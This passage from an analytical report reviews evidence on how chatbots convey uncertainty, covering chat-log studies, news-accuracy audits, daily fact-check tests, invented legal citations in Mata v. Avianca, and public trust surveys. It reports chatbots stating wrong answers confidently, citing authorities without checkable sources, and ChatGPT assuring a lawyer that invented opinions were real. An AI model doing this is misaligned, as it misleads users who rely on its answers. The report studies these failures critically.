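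The two kinds of study also measured different behaviour. Kim's participants checked answers by searching the internet, which a chat log doesn't record. A user who reads "I'm not certain", finds the right answer on another site and then asks the next question counts as accepting the answer. Someone who distrusts an answer and leaves isn't counted, because the analysis only includes answers that received a reply. Logs could therefore miss much of a hedge's effect on reliance.

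Users' replies don't show whether they believe an answer, since a user may ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they already believe. The share of replies that Biswas and Lin counted as accepting, 71.3%, doesn't measure how confident the system seemed to users.

The ratios also can't show that hedges caused the extra checking. If chatbots hedge more on difficult questions and also make more mistakes on them, users will challenge more hedged answers even if they ignore the hedges. The ratios could also understate the effect of hedges, because a user has less reason to ask "Are you sure?" when the answer has already said that it might be wrong. A company could separate these possibilities by adding or removing hedges at random in real conversations. It could also record whether the answers were right, since the logs don't show whether users questioned the wrong answers.

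### Claims of authority and missing links

Answers in the same logs claimed support far more often than they gave a web address. Biswas and Lin flagged language that appeared to invoke research, reports, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the usable answers, and found an explicit web address in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. In a small check, only 67% of the flagged answers actually invoked an authority, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1.

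Invoking an authority and including a web address had a correlation of only 0.03. Combined with the overall rates, this implies that roughly 1.8% of the answers that invoked an authority contained a web address, compared with 1.1% of the others. Mentioning research was therefore a very weak sign that an answer would give the reader something to check.

The true share of answers with sources is probably higher, because the saved conversations may omit some of what appeared on screen, such as the separate panels where ChatGPT and Gemini can show sources. Perplexity's saved conversations do have fields for sources, but 39.8% of its answers with citation-like wording had no source in those fields or in the text. These answers made up about 4% of all Perplexity answers.

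### Wrong answers that search tools didn't hedge

Auditors usually can't tell from conversation logs which answers were right, but they can ask deployed products questions whose answers they already know. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on 200 excerpts from news articles. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

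CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Even if all 15 of those responses were wrong, 119 of the 134 errors (89%) came without a warning.

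The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Comparing only the number of right answers would have favoured the paid versions, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess. Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered, although none of the publishers had blocked its access. An audit that counted only errors would have overstated how well Copilot performed.

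The links could also mislead. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages, which readers would have discovered only by opening the links.

CJR acknowledges that the test had limits. Few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once, so a second run might have given a different answer. The tools have also changed a lot since February 2025. The results are good evidence that deployed products could fail at a simple search without expressing doubt, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary questions or for current products.

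### Journalists' ratings of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger audit, which used real questions from news audiences. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, led the study with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries generated answers with the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, then assessed them.

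The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of 2,709 responses. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a cited page that didn't support the claim, which affected 31% of responses. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. The broadcasters also compete with these products for audiences, and the journalists often judged how an assistant had treated their own organisation's work.

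The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. In the chat logs, Biswas and Lin found refusals in about 0.6% of the usable answers, though that figure excludes refusals with no claim to check. The EBU study didn't count how many wrong answers were hedged, so its evidence about tone comes from examples. When Finnish journalists asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

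Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the assistants' answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of their answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If the assistants' wording tracked their reliability, it would have been much more tentative on the trade war question. But ChatGPT told a Spanish broadcaster that Trump was "not only starting a trade war" but had already escalated it.

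It isn't clear that chatbots became less accurate as they stopped refusing to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots' refusal rate on its questions fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, after they began searching the web. It blamed this change for a rise in false answers. But in the BBC's part of the EBU study, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, while refusals fell from 13 to 1. Twelve of the 13 earlier refusals came from Gemini, so the drop in refusals mostly reflects one product. The two rounds also used different versions of the products and only a few hundred answers each.

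GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions in OpenAI's self-reported results, so refusal rates near zero are not inevitable. But developers choose which tests to publish, and a model that declines to give a date from memory may behave differently when it can look it up.

### Audits from 2026

Polish researchers repeated the news study and presented their results in January 2026. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that the results were similar to those from other countries. In May, the startup Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

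Forum AI also said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If so, readers who trusted polish would tend to choose the wrong answers. But length could explain the pattern if the polished answers were longer and more detailed, because they would contain more claims that could be wrong. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims would contain an error 18% of the time, and one with 30 claims 45% of the time. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding needs independent confirmation.

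The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on questions about public services. It reported that every model's answers varied greatly in quality and rarely indicated a lack of knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

The most recent of these audits also shows how much an answer can change from day to day. From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

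TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, gives several examples. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Asked for the year, several chatbots answered correctly on some days but said 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. This figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August, because Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 that ran to that date.

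Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that right and outdated answers came in the same confident tone. This is his summary of the findings, not a measured rate of hedging. In the football example, someone who asked on a single day would have had no sign that the answer would be different on another. The variation doesn't cleanly measure the model's confidence, because a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages each day, or the company may have updated the model. For the user, however, the result is much the same as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

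Full Fact also scored whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty, but as part of a broader criterion that included citing good sources and separating fact from opinion. A chatbot could do well on it by adding links, without getting better at showing which answers were doubtful.

### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited opinions that ChatGPT invented. The case is unusually informative because the record includes the false answer, a lawyer's follow-up question and ChatGPT's assurance that the opinions were real.

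Like a doctor's report of a patient who became ill after taking a drug, a case like this shows that something can happen and suggests how, but not how often. To estimate a rate, one would need to know how many court filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot and how many of those contained invented citations that nobody noticed. A database of 1,000 cases would imply a rate of 0.1% if lawyers had used chatbots for a million filings and the courts had caught every invented citation, but 10% if lawyers had used them for 20,000 filings and the courts had caught only half.

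The number of known cases could also rise while chatbots became more accurate, if more lawyers used them or if judges and opposing lawyers checked citations more often. Fabricated legal citations are unusually easy to catch because the other side has a strong interest in looking them up and can check whether the case exists. Few people have the same reason to check a chatbot's answer about a recipe or a stranger's birthday, so court cases may greatly overrepresent one kind of error.

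Incident records don't usually establish that confident wording caused the harm. A lawyer short of time might have filed the same citations even if the answer had begun with "I think". The follow-up question in *Mata* suggests that the lawyer had some doubt and that ChatGPT's assurance helped remove it, but few records are detailed enough to show this.

The same limits apply to collections of chatbot errors outside the courts. For example, Full Fact reported that Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Fact-checkers find these errors by looking for false claims that are spreading, so their lists aren't a random sample of what chatbots say.

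### What surveys of trust ask

Surveys can reach people who never share their conversations, but most of the available ones cover trust in general. A BBC survey published alongside the EBU study found that just over a third of UK adults completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. A survey by the consumer organisation Which? found that 51% of UK adults used AI to search for information online. According to TechRound, nearly half of these users trusted what they found to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users.

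The two results are hard to reconcile. If just under half of 51% of adults trust AI search to at least a reasonable extent, that is about a quarter of all adults, fewer than the third who told the BBC they trusted AI summaries completely. People who don't use AI to search could account for the difference, or people may think summarising a text is easier than finding an answer. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. Neither figure reliably estimates how much the public trusts a particular answer.

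Some of users' trust in AI answers is misplaced. When Which? tested AI tools on consumer questions, ChatGPT wrote that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. It isn't for UK residents, who don't need a visa. Copilot wrote that passengers were always entitled to a full refund if their flight was delayed or cancelled, which is also wrong. "Mandatory" and "always" leave no room for exceptions, so a reader could reasonably take both answers as certain.

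The EBU study cites an American survey in which only 24% of those who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. Yet few seem to look at the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

The share of people who get news from chatbots is still small but growing. It was 7% in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey and 10% in its 2026 survey, which Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites.

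None of these surveys asked what people think a chatbot's confident tone means. Someone who says they trust AI may believe that the system would flag answers it is unsure of, or simply that most of its answers are right. Only the first belief would make an unhedged answer seem especially reliable. A survey could distinguish between these beliefs by showing people the same answer with and without a hedge and asking, for each version, how sure the system was and how many such answers out of 100 would be right.
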